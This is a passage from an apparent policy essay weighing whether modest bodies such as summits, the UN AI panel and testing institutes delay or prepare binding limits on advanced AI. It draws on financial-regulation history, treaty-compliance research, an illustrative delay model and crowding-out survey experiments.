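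The Forum became more useful once markets began to fail. In September 2007 it set up a working group of senior central bankers and regulators, which made 67 recommendations the following April. Mario Draghi, the Forum's chair, later wrote in a statement published by the G7 and G20 Research Groups that G20 leaders had put many of these reforms into their action plan of November 2008. At their London summit in April 2009, the leaders turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board.

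The Bank for International Settlements' press release *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial Stability Board* (2009) lists most of what the Board kept from the Forum and added to it. The table combines that list with details from Pagliari.

| Feature | Forum (1999–2009) | Board (from 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Assess weaknesses in the financial system, oversee the response, help authorities share information | The same, plus six more, including reviews of the standard-setters' work and planning for cross-border crises |
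| Member countries and territories | The G7, later also Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland | All of these, the rest of the G20, Spain and the European Commission |
| Members' commitments | Voluntary reviews against the twelve standards | Put international standards into practice and undergo regular peer reviews |
| Staff | Fewer than ten | About 20 in 2012, under a full-time secretary general |
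| Reports to | G7 | G20 |
| Legal force of its decisions | None | None |

The leaders reused the Forum's mandate, members, base in Basel and links to the standard-setters. They could also change the Forum quickly because no treaty governed it. The Financial Stability Board's *History of the FSB* dates the original Charter to September 2009, five months after the London summit, and members adopted an amended version in 2012. But the Charter was easy to write and amend partly because it creates no legal obligations. A binding treaty would probably have taken much longer.

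It is less clear that already having the Forum saved governments much work in setting up a new body. Tietmeyer's report and the Forum's first meeting both came in the first few months of 1999, so governments could presumably have founded another small coordinating body fairly quickly in 2009. The existing list of reforms may have been more useful, since leaders meeting during a crisis had no time to draw one up.

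The Forum had a poor record as a place to meet. Two weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, it effectively had to abort a meeting because too few people came, according to CIGI (2012), a Canadian think tank. The G20, which had existed as a meeting of finance ministers since 1999, became the main political forum instead, and held its first meeting of presidents and prime ministers in November 2008. Governments used an institution they already had, as Jupille, Mattli and Snidal would expect, but not the one they had designed for financial crises.

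The Board was stronger than the Forum in at least one important respect. By January 2010 all of its member countries and territories, including those that had previously refused, had undergone the IMF and World Bank review or were undergoing it. Yet it is still a modest body in the sense used here, because it works by consensus and cannot punish a member. It threatened to name non-member countries that would not cooperate, but an initial review of 61 singled out only Venezuela and Libya's former regime.

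The journalist Paul Blustein, who read thousands of pages of the Forum's and the IMF's confidential documents, doubted that the change was substantial. In *Arbiters Amiss* (2013), he noted that the Board had about 25 staff, more than two-thirds of them on loan from governments and other institutions. He expected members to go easy on one another in peer reviews, because harsh reviewers could expect the same treatment in return.

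This case shows that governments can quickly build a somewhat stronger body on a weak one, but it is not an example of escalation to binding international limits. Basel III, the tougher set of bank capital rules that followed in 2010, came from a different existing committee, which also had no power to bind anyone. The rules became law only where governments enacted them.

### Whether the Forum had reassured anyone before the crash

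The Forum's public statements before the crash were mildly reassuring but also contained warnings. In January 2007, participants at a regional meeting noted the "current benign global financial conditions", according to BIS's *Financial Stability Forum concludes its European regional meeting* (2007). Two months later, the Financial Stability Forum (2007) mentioned concern about American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) and said nobody knew how the instruments banks used to pass on credit risk would behave under stress. In April, Draghi said in *Statement by Mario Draghi* (2007) that the recent turbulence had taken place amid strong balance sheets, and he repeated the questions about those instruments.

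*Financial Stability Forum meets in New York* (Langton, 2007) reported that even in September 2007, with markets already in trouble, the Forum's members agreed that the world economy generally remained strong and that credit problems affected only a small share of credit instruments. A finance minister who read only those lines could have felt reassured. Few voters are likely to have been, since Blustein describes the Forum as very little known and highly secretive.

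There is better evidence that officials reassured one another. At the Forum's March 2007 meeting, US Federal Reserve governor Randall Kroszner told members that troubled mortgages made up only seven to eight per cent of the American total and that there was little sign of the damage spreading. CIGI, whose account draws on the confidential minutes, found no record that anyone disagreed. A former member recalled "great defensiveness, and excessive politeness" at the meetings.

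The Forum did not create this apparent false reassurance. Kroszner was repeating what American policymakers, including the chairman of the Federal Reserve, were saying at the time, and officials would probably have believed it without the Forum. CIGI's account also concludes that the Forum's inaction was not a major factor in making the crisis possible. The more worrying possibility for AI is that members of a network of testing institutes could also, out of politeness, accept one another's assurances about their own companies.

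There is also little sign that the Forum delayed anything stronger. Pagliari writes that its design reflected the G7 countries' preference for gradual reform over ambitious new institutions with power over their domestic rules. That preference predated the Forum and is enough to explain both its weakness and the ten years without a stronger body.

### Human rights treaties as a test of leverage

The Forum was almost no use to campaigners because hardly anyone outside finance had heard of it. Human rights treaties are a better test of whether weak promises help people who want stronger action. Many governments have signed them, some have ignored them, and enforcement is usually weak. But they are legally binding, so on paper they are stronger than a summit declaration on AI.

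In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the American law professor Oona Hathaway compared governments' treaty membership with their conduct. Her data covered 166 countries over nearly forty years and five subjects: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after she controlled for other influences on conduct, ratification was often associated with worse practices than expected. The exception was full democracies, where she found some evidence of better practices after ratification.

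Hathaway suggested that a treaty both sets rules and lets a government express support for a cause. Where nobody monitors the rules closely, a government can get credit for expressing support without changing much, and outsiders may then put less pressure on it. This resembles the argument that weak bodies reassure people and reduce the demand for action. Her statistics fit that explanation but do not prove it. Governments with worsening records may ratify because they are already under pressure, and observers may find more abuses in a country that has agreed to report on itself.

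In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied government repression in about 150 countries between 1976 and 1999. They compared each government's level of repression with the human rights treaties it had ratified and with its citizens' memberships in international non-governmental organisations. Ratification alone did not reduce repression, and sometimes coincided with more of it. Governments tended to be less repressive in countries where citizens held more of these memberships.

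They called this the "paradox of empty promises". A government that signs a treaty for show still adds to the legitimacy of human rights as a standard, which activists can then use against governments, including ones that never meant to comply. Their study supports the claim about activists only indirectly, because memberships in international organisations measure how connected a society is, not how often activists invoke a treaty. A government that lets its citizens join such groups may also have been becoming less repressive anyway.

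Together, the two studies give little support to the idea that signing a weak agreement improves conduct by itself. If the leverage mechanism works, it works where independent groups can organise, which is a problem for an AI agreement that has to bind China as well as the United States. Campaigners also need a promise specific enough that they can show when a government has broken it, such as a pledge to publish a safety policy by a certain date rather than a statement that AI should benefit humanity.

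### Strengthening the AI institutions that already exist

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It describes the existing institutions as a weak *regime complex*, a set of overlapping bodies with some links between them and nobody in overall charge, and recommends strengthening that complex before adding new bodies. Floridi, one of the four authors, classed the summit declarations as substitutes for binding rules in his paper two years later. The positions are compatible because the 2024 paper recommends better-coordinated institutions, not more declarations.

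They compare two ways forward. The first is to build new central institutions, such as an atomic energy agency for AI. They think such a body would be brittle when the technology changes fast, would need unprecedented access to private companies, and would be at greater risk of capture by those companies than the original agency was. They also argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear material. Miotti disagrees with the last point because he thinks governments could monitor a ban through the few suppliers of advanced chips. If he is right, one of the main objections to a central inspectorate is much weaker.

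They would align the goals of existing bodies, have them share information and set up ways to settle conflicts over who does what. Progress could then continue in one forum while rivalry blocks another. They give expert knowledge the highest priority and suggest the OECD as a stopgap source, because G20 leaders had already drawn on its AI principles. The OECD could publish indicators and rankings that let governments compare themselves with one another. The more representative G20 could delegate particular projects to the OECD to address the complaint that the OECD is mostly European, as the G20 has done with parts of international tax policy.

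Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the existing bodies had achieved little. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by March 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to implement its policy tools. Every G20 member supports fairness in AI, but the principle is so broad that a campaigner could hardly hold the EU or China to it. In the EU, fairness has been a reason to ban some facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise a person's ethnicity in the name of social stability.

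They also concede that a loose network makes it easier for governments and companies to shirk responsibility or break promises, as both have done on climate. They still think climate policy supports their approach, because decades of bargaining over a central agreement ended in the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, after which governments turned to a more decentralised system. They hope this approach will bring better coordination and gradual progress. Those would be useful but fall well short of stronger action, so their paper better supports improving modest bodies than expecting them to turn into something else.

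Some of the history they cite favours the step-by-step view. The International Atomic Energy Agency gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, more than a decade after its founding, and decades of scientific cooperation came before the IPCC. They use these examples to explain why nobody could easily copy either body for AI today. A supporter of the UN's panel could reply that the panel is a way to start the cooperation that AI still needs.

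Proposals from 2026 make the same argument more urgently. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) argues that the world is "not starting from scratch", citing the UNESCO recommendation. It calls for internationally verified standards, which would go well beyond anything UNESCO can require. The NYU Center on International Cooperation seeks smaller gains from the UN's Global Dialogue. It recommends using the months before the May 2027 session to work on subjects where governments already seem close to agreement, especially protecting children from AI-related harm.

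Starting with child protection is sensible diplomacy, and agreement there might build trust. But that agreement would settle few of the questions involved in limiting powerful models, such as how to measure a dangerous capability or who may enter a data centre. Finland, Norway and more than twenty other countries have asked for an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI, and their negotiators would still have to answer those questions.

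### Lower costs do not create political will

The argument's main weakness is that making escalation easier does not make governments want it. Suppose a binding treaty would impose a burden of 10 units on a government, counting money, lost freedom and political trouble, and an existing body reduces that burden to 7. If the government puts the treaty's benefit at 3, it will refuse with or without the body. If a frightening accident raises the benefit to 8, it will sign only if the body exists. If the benefit reaches 15, it will sign either way, though perhaps sooner with the body's help. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the body decides the outcome only when political will falls within a fairly narrow range.

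The history of the Financial Stability Forum fits this pattern. For most of its first decade, the United States preferred a quiet forum, and the Forum stayed quiet. Then a crisis began in the American mortgage market. Helleiner (2010), in *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board?*, links the Board's creation to an American-led effort to strengthen international financial standards. The Forum's meetings had not caused this change in the American position. The United States, the Forum's most powerful member, refused even to submit to a review until 2008, after the crisis had begun.

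Governments can also lose the will to act after they have escalated, even when a standing body helped them reach agreement. In 2021 the OECD brokered an agreement on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15 per cent, using a forum it had already built for talks on tax avoidance. IPS Journal's article welcomes the agreement but reports that the effort unravelled when President Trump returned to office and withdrew the United States, the largest economy in the deal.

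A modest AI body is therefore most valuable if it prepares for a moment when leaders suddenly, and perhaps briefly, want limits. Agreed tests for dangerous capabilities, a draft inspection procedure, and officials in Washington and Beijing who know whom to call could each save months of argument. Another general declaration would save little time, because ministers would still have to negotiate everything it left out.

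## The case that weak bodies change little, and where the three views part

According to the third view, a modest body is a symptom of weak political will and has little effect on when stronger action comes. If the UN had never created its scientific panel on AI, the governments that now resist binding limits would still resist them.

### Governments choose promises they can keep

The best-known argument for this view is in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Several scholars of international law had recently reported that states kept most of their treaty promises, even though they rarely faced punishment for breaking them. These scholars concluded that treaties need good management, such as technical help and ways to settle disputes, more than they need penalties.

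Downs and colleagues compared this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and in a rival district that has made no cuts. She hears equally few mistakes in both places and decides that rehearsals are useless, but an orchestra with little time to rehearse will choose easier music.

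Governments also rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may show only that the treaties were easy to comply with. Downs and colleagues measured difficulty by a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

They used a model of a trade deal to explain why deep treaties need penalties. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Both gain from the deal, but each would gain more by cheating while the other kept its word. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. Each side can deter the other only by threatening to raise its own tariffs again. In the model, the threat of retaliating for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more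 than about 37 per cent.

The history of arms control gave them some support. An interim agreement in 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II, the next agreement, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington naval treaty, which the great powers made after the First World War, set much stricter limits, but the United States, Japan and Italy all built ships heavier than the treaty allowed or than they had announced.

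Some later agreements, such as the treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles in Europe, were deep but had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledged these exceptions but doubted that they were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway. That may be right, but to measure a treaty's depth they had to estimate what states would have done without it, and they admitted that such estimates are crude.

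A binding limit on AI development would be a deep agreement and would need serious penalties, because a state that secretly kept training more powerful models might gain a large lead over those that stopped. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites research by Hoffman and others which found that treaties work better when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement. It also describes a proposal in which an international organisation would certify countries that meet AI standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. A modest body could not impose anything like this. If governments are unwilling to support enforcement, a body that can only advise or convene will not determine whether a deep treaty succeeds.

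Downs and colleagues did not make that last argument, because they were writing about compliance, not public reassurance. They explained why weak political will produces weak institutions. To conclude that weak institutions are harmless, one must also assume that they do not weaken political will further. But a panel could change what voters believe without directly changing any government's policy.

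A weak treaty also does not always mean that a government lacked the will for a stronger one. In Battaglini and Harstad's election model, a government may choose a weak treaty simply to win votes. An observer who saw only the treaty would underestimate what the government could have agreed to.

If modest bodies matter little, something else must explain why governments sometimes act. Downs and colleagues thought that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had produced more international cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. For AI, the cause might be a frightening accident, a change of government in Washington or a cheap way to check what a data centre is doing.

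They also suspected a trade-off between depth and *breadth*, which is how many of the relevant actors take part. A small group of committed states can set and enforce strict rules, while a large group has to accommodate its most reluctant members. They said they did not know whether the trade-off was real, and Downs, Danish and Barsoom returned to it in a later study of environmental agreements. Most of the AI bodies have chosen breadth. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes the Shanghai organisation as a bet that many states will prefer a body whose only requirement is sovereignty. If the trade-off is real, adding members to such a body will make binding limits harder to agree.

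### The selection problem

States choose which institutions to join and how strong to make them. This creates a *selection problem*, because whatever led a government to make those choices may also explain what it did next.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a well-studied example. Members that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as imports. The political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict these payments. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the promise itself caused this difference.

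She found that among countries that eventually accepted the article, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before they signed. The IMF generally encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed their restrictions, which is why much of the improvement came before signing.

Von Stein compared the usual method to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. Political will, which nobody can measure directly, may lead a government both to sign and to behave well. When she used a statistical method meant to account for such hidden causes, the estimated effect fell to 13 points. She concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

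Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can select willing governments and also hold them to their promises when compliance becomes difficult. A government may also have removed its restrictions early because it planned to sign, in which case the treaty deserves some of the credit. They argued that most of the gap between the two estimates came from other statistical choices, such as how to allow for the time since a country's last restriction. With those choices held fixed, correcting for selection reduced the estimate for countries one year past their last restriction from about 16 points to 13. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they found an effect close to the original.

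Their theoretical point also applies to modest AI bodies, which could be both a symptom of weak will and a cause of further delay. But the size of each effect is hard to establish, and correcting for selection can overturn a result that looks obvious. Countries that ratified the 1985 Helsinki Protocol significantly cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, found that the protocol itself had no discernible effect on those cuts, although other researchers have given it some credit.

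Selection can bias the evidence on modest bodies in either direction, because how much governments care about a problem affects whether they create a body for it and how strong they make it. Weak bodies will look like causes of delay if a researcher compares problems that have them with problems that have strong ones, and like useful first steps if the comparison is with problems that have no body at all.

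Supporters of all three views can easily cite the history of oil pollution from tankers. According to Downs and colleagues, international limits on deliberate discharges had little success between 1954 and 1978, when tankers were releasing between three and thirty times the legal amount. The International Maritime Organization then switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could turn away or detain ships without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. Almost all tankers complied with the equipment rule.

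The dates fit all three views. Someone who fears false reassurance can point to 24 years of weak rules. A defender of standing bodies can reply that governments used the existing organisation to strengthen those rules. A supporter of the third view can say that the rules changed when governments became willing to enforce them, and would have changed then under any organisation.

Von Stein's approach suggests checking the trend before the institution existed. If public demand for binding AI rules was already falling before a summit, the summit cannot have caused that part of the decline. Survey experiments can also avoid the problem, because researchers randomly choose which respondents read about a modest measure. These experiments can measure a change in opinion, but not a delay in a treaty.

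### A model in which a body both delays and prepares

A small model shows how reassurance and preparation can pull against each other. Its numbers are illustrative and not estimates of anything.

Let *h* be the chance, in any given month, that political demand becomes strong enough for governments to commit themselves to stronger action. The average wait for that moment is 1/*h* months, so a monthly chance of one in 48 means an average wait of four years. Let *L* be the number of months from that moment to a working regime, including the time needed to negotiate a treaty, ratify it and train inspectors. The expected wait is then:

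1/*h* + *L*

Now add a modest body. It reassures people, which cuts *h* by a fraction *r*, and it does some of the preparation in advance, which cuts *L* by *s* months. The expected wait becomes:

1/((1 − *r*)*h*) + *L* − *s*

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the change that the body causes. It produces a net delay only if:

*r*/((1 − *r*)*h*) > *s*

Suppose the average wait for sufficient demand would be 48 months without the body, and the body saves 18 months of preparation. If the body cuts the monthly chance of sufficient demand arising by a fifth (*r* = 0.2), reassurance adds 12 months to the wait, and stronger action comes 6 months sooner on average. If it cuts that chance by two-fifths (*r* = 0.4), reassurance adds 32 months, and stronger action comes 14 months later on average. The table repeats the calculation for other waiting times, always with 18 months saved.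 A body that cuts the chance by more than the break-even value delays stronger action on average.

| Average wait for demand without the body | Effect if *r* = 0.2 | Effect if *r* = 0.4 | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months sooner | 10 months sooner | 0.60 |
| 48 months | 6 months sooner | 14 months later | 0.27 |
| 120 months | 12 months later | 62 months later | 0.13 |

Reassurance does the most harm when strong demand for action is rare. If alarm about AI reaches the necessary level about once a year, a body that causes governments to miss one opportunity delays action by only a year or so. If it reaches that level once a decade, the delay may be ten years. The time that preparation saves does not grow in the same way, because a body can never save more time than the preparation would have taken.

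The third view corresponds to values of *r* and *s* close to zero. The model also shows why supporters of this view pay more attention to accidents and elections than to institutions. Anything that halved the average wait for demand from 48 months to 24 would save more time than the body's 18 months of preparation.

Either effect could also have the opposite sign. If campaigners use a summit pledge to embarrass a government into acting, or if an existing body makes a treaty easy enough to reach that less pressure is needed, the monthly chance rises and *r* is negative. If a body's consensus rule lets one member obstruct the negotiations, *s* is negative.

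The model leaves out how strong the eventual action is. A body might lead to a treaty a year sooner but pass its own weak voting rules on to that treaty, and an earlier treaty that nobody can enforce may be worse than a later one with inspectors.

It also leaves out any deadline after which limits would come too late to help. With a deadline, the average wait can be misleading. Suppose that setting up a regime takes 30 months without the body and 12 with it, and that the body cuts the monthly chance of sufficient demand arriving by two-fifths, from one in 48 to one in 80. On average, the body delays the regime by 14 months, as before. But if the regime has to be working within three years, the body raises the chance of success from about 12 per cent to 26 per cent, because without the body, sufficient demand would have to arrive in the first six months. If the deadline is ten years away,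 the body lowers the chance from about 85 per cent to 74 per cent.

A short deadline can therefore favour a body that causes delay on average, but only if that body has already done the preparation. A new institution may reassure people on the day it opens but need years to produce anything an inspectorate could use.

### The cruxes

The model identifies four questions on which the three views disagree, and the answers to which could change a reasonable person's mind.

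One point of disagreement is whether political demand falls at all when people learn about a modest body. Survey experiments give some estimates of how much support for stronger measures drops. But *r* measures the drop in the chance that leaders act, which may be larger or smaller than the drop in public support. Losing a few supporters could matter a great deal if a treaty has barely enough backing to pass, while losing many could change nothing if leaders are ignoring the public anyway.

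The three views also differ on whether weak agreements become strong ones. Downs and colleagues accepted that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but expected further progress to depend on dealing with states that have good reasons to cheat. If they are right, negotiators who inherit definitions and meeting schedules from a modest body will still have the hardest work to do.

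The time saved in the model is real only if leaders use the body when a crisis comes. After the 2008 financial crash, leaders rebuilt the Financial Stability Forum but did their main bargaining in the G20. If governments respond to an AI disaster by bypassing the existing bodies and negotiating in a small group, the preparation may save little or no time, and any earlier loss of demand for stronger action will have done harm with no offsetting benefit.

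The last crux is how much time there is, and forecasts from 2026 differ widely. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, unless developers deliberately slowed down, 2027 would probably bring AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. They revised their view after METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under half. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that workplace data from OpenAI and Google showed far slower progress on real research tasks than the fast forecasts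 predict.

None of these forecasts gives a date after which limits on AI would be useless, but the fast ones leave very little time for a modest body to become useful. The UN's Global Dialogue, for example, does not meet again until May 2027. If the November forecast is right, the Dialogue would have to help prepare for binding limits that same year. If Naam is right, governments may have time to build on it, but any reassurance would also have more time to do harm.

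## Whether modest measures lower support for strong ones: the experiments

Survey experiments can test whether modest measures lower support for strong ones, which is the first half of the argument about false reassurance. They avoid the selection problem in the historical record because researchers randomly choose which respondents read about a modest measure before saying how strongly they support a stronger one. Researchers call a fall in support *crowding out* and a rise *crowding in*. Nearly all of these experiments are about the environment, and their results conflict.

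### When a whole industry volunteers

The strongest evidence that companies can head off strict regulation by restraining themselves a little comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018). They ran experiments with voters, government officials and activists, and the American bird conservation group Audubon helped them study the activists. Relatively modest voluntary schemes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

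Of the three groups, officials most resemble the people who would negotiate an AI treaty, so professional experience may not protect negotiators from this effect.

Floridi expects people who follow an issue closely to recognize empty measures, and the general public to be reassured by them. The result for activists is some evidence against this, but activists are an imperfect stand-in for experts because they may care about birds without knowing much about regulation.

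Some of the fall in support may also be reasonable, because a strict law would cut less pollution if every firm in the industry already polluted a little less.

Full participation may be so reassuring because it is easy to judge. Anyone can understand that all the firms have signed up, but few people know whether a given cut in pesticide use is large or small. When only some firms join, a law also has an obvious purpose, which is to deal with the firms that stayed out.

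Applying the same reasoning to diplomacy means extrapolating from voluntary pollution schemes. If it holds, a universal but shallow body would reassure people most. The UN's Global Dialogue, which is open to every member state, would then reduce demand for binding rules more than the testing network, which lacks China. Downs and colleagues suspected that broad agreements tend to be shallow, so the most reassuring bodies might also do the least. But the firms in the pollution schemes had at least agreed to change their conduct, whereas a government can attend the Dialogue without changing anything, and people who know that may not be reassured.

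### Later tests with real companies

Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found little sign that companies' voluntary environmental, social and governance (ESG) efforts reduce support for government regulation. They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to resemble the American population, and registered their plans in advance.

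In an experiment on plastic waste, some participants read about Coca-Cola's voluntary pledges and others did not. Participants also either read that the company supported a proposed law on bottle deposits, read that it opposed the law, or read nothing about its position. The pledges made Coca-Cola look more moral and credible, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They also did not make the company more persuasive when it supported or opposed the law.

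In the other experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinion as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views on them and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce use of the insecticides, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, which gave them a respectable reason to oppose it.

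Kim and colleagues measured a rise in support for regulation of about 3 points out of 100 by comparing separate groups, and of about 5 by comparing the same people's answers before and after reading. They considered both changes too small to matter much.

Two beliefs with opposing effects may explain why the overall effect was so small. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to fight regulation, and people who thought so tended to support regulation more. But readers also thought that somebody was already fixing the problem, and people who thought that tended to support regulation less. Critics of weak AI bodies worry about this second belief. Readers did form it here, but the first belief may have outweighed it.

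Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which an entire industry joins a voluntary scheme. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check on their beliefs about companies' efforts, support fell by less than 2 points, a drop that was only marginally significant. They had asked the same people twice, and people who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which could hide some crowding out. But the larger of the two effects in the Walmart test came from the same method, so the method is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

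Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, also found that voluntary action can raise support for laws. In two studies, they asked people whether they wanted legislation to make practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs compulsory. Support could rise when companies announced that they were changing their practices, although the effect depended on people's political views. Kim and colleagues mention earlier research in which commitments by individual firms moderately raised support for regulation, particularly among conservatives.

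The laws in Dana and Nadler's studies would have required what some companies had already chosen to do. That is a small step, and a company that sells cage-free eggs has shown that it is affordable. The equivalent for AI would be a law requiring every developer to publish a safety policy after several had done so voluntarily. A ban on superintelligence would go far beyond anything a company has volunteered to do, so these results provide little evidence about whether voluntary measures would raise or lower support for one.

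### A painless alternative to a carbon tax

Experiments that offered people both a cheap policy and a costly one found much larger drops in support. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein asked respondents to imagine that they were policymakers. The costly policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions. The cheap one was a *nudge*, a measure that steers people's choices without forcing them. It would sign households up for renewable energy by default but let them opt out.

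In some experiments, one group could adopt the tax or do nothing, while another could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. In others, everyone considered both policies, but some decided on the nudge before the tax and some after it. The table shows the share of people who chose to adopt the tax.

| Experiment | Tax alone or first | Nudge also available or first | Statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level? |
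|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge available | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Repeat with a larger sample | 72% | 63% | No, narrowly |
| Same, with the tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% | No |
| New sample, costs stressed | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Same, but with a nudge about retirement saving | 44% | 44% | No |
| Nudge decided first | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Nudge decided first, by graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% | Yes |
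| Nudge decided first, in a later sample | 70% | 60% | No, narrowly |

The retirement nudge, which was on an unrelated subject, did not change support for the tax, so it is unlikely that people simply disliked adopting two policies at once. The effect also ran in only one direction, since considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at around 86 per cent in the main experiment on the order of decisions.

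The experiments in which people decided on the nudge first are the most relevant to modest AI bodies, because such bodies already exist as leaders consider a treaty today. These experiments also suggest that expertise offers limited protection against the effect. More than half of the 641 policy school graduates said they had held jobs in which they influenced public policy, and Hagmann and colleagues also found the effect when they analyzed this group separately.

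Hagmann and colleagues think the nudge offers "false hope" that a society can solve a problem without paying much. Respondents generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. But even people who knew the tax was more effective were less willing to adopt it when the nudge was available, so overrating the nudge explains only part of the effect.

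In the last experiment, some respondents learned before voting that the nudge would have a small total effect and that most emissions came from other sources. Of these, 72 per cent supported the tax, compared with 60 per cent of those who considered the nudge first without this information. Telling people that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes raised support for the tax by about as much. Support for the nudge hardly changed, so people didn't need to reject the weak measure to support the strong one.

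This is encouraging for modest bodies that state their limits openly. If people respond to AI as they did to energy, prominent reminders that Britain's testing institute is not a regulator and does not certify systems as safe could remove much of the false reassurance without reducing support for the institute. But most people will read a headline about the institute rather than its founding document, so they may miss a disclaimer that appears only there.

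### Household effort and climate policy

A person's own efforts can have a similar effect on support for government action. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan ran a campaign to save electricity. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, half read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken. The rest either read about the campaign without a checklist or read nothing about it.

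People who filled in the checklist were about 13 per cent less likely to support a higher carbon tax, according to Stanford News' *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017). They were also more likely to say that individual effort mattered more than government action, and that saving energy should not be a top national priority. A checklist with just one very easy action had no effect on support for the tax.

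Werfel's explanation is that the checklist made people feel they had made enough progress. He also tested whether remembering a good deed made people feel morally entitled to do less, but the result was inconclusive. The effect was largest among people who had taken the most actions and those who cared most about the environment. Kaitlin Raimi of the University of Michigan called the effects small but "enough to sway the outcome of a close election" in a commentary quoted in climatechange.ie's *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy*.

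Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a similar result from New Zealand. Researchers surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties and gave some of them information about the importance of individual action on climate change. Those who received it supported climate policy for agriculture less. The information had less effect on support for policies to protect wildlife, which fits the finding that a retirement nudge did not crowd out a carbon tax.

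Other research suggests that this effect is uncommon. *Moderating spillover* found that reflecting on one's own green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and only under certain conditions. One was that researchers presented the policy as costly to individuals and not to industry. In a review, Raimi (2022) concluded that crowding-out effects are often small and not inevitable, but worth avoiding because the risks of climate change are serious.

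The cost condition suggests less crowding out for limits on the most powerful AI models than for a carbon tax. The tax raises household bills, so people have a reason to hope that something cheaper will do. The AI limits would fall mainly on a few companies, at least at first. Crowding out could be stronger if people came to think the limits would mean losing jobs, medical advances or tools they use every day.

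*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) also found no crowding out. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, researchers offered some people a chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund. Such investing, like saving energy at home, lets people feel that they have already contributed. The offer did not reduce support for climate regulation, and if anything raised it slightly. A repeat in Britain gave similar results. The researchers measured political donations as well as voting intentions. Donations are better evidence about political behaviour than ratings on a scale, because donors give up money.

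### What surveys on AI show

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to hear about an AI summit, a testing institute or a company's safety pledge and then measured their support for binding rules. Existing research on AI offers some useful hints but does not test whether modest measures lower support for strong ones.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest in method. It reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents compared invented policies whose features varied at random. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority and international regulation to national regulation. However, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms to government authority, and people in India and South Africa showed no significant preference between the two. These results show what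 people would choose if they could have any of the policies, but not whether an existing weak policy lowers support for a strong one.

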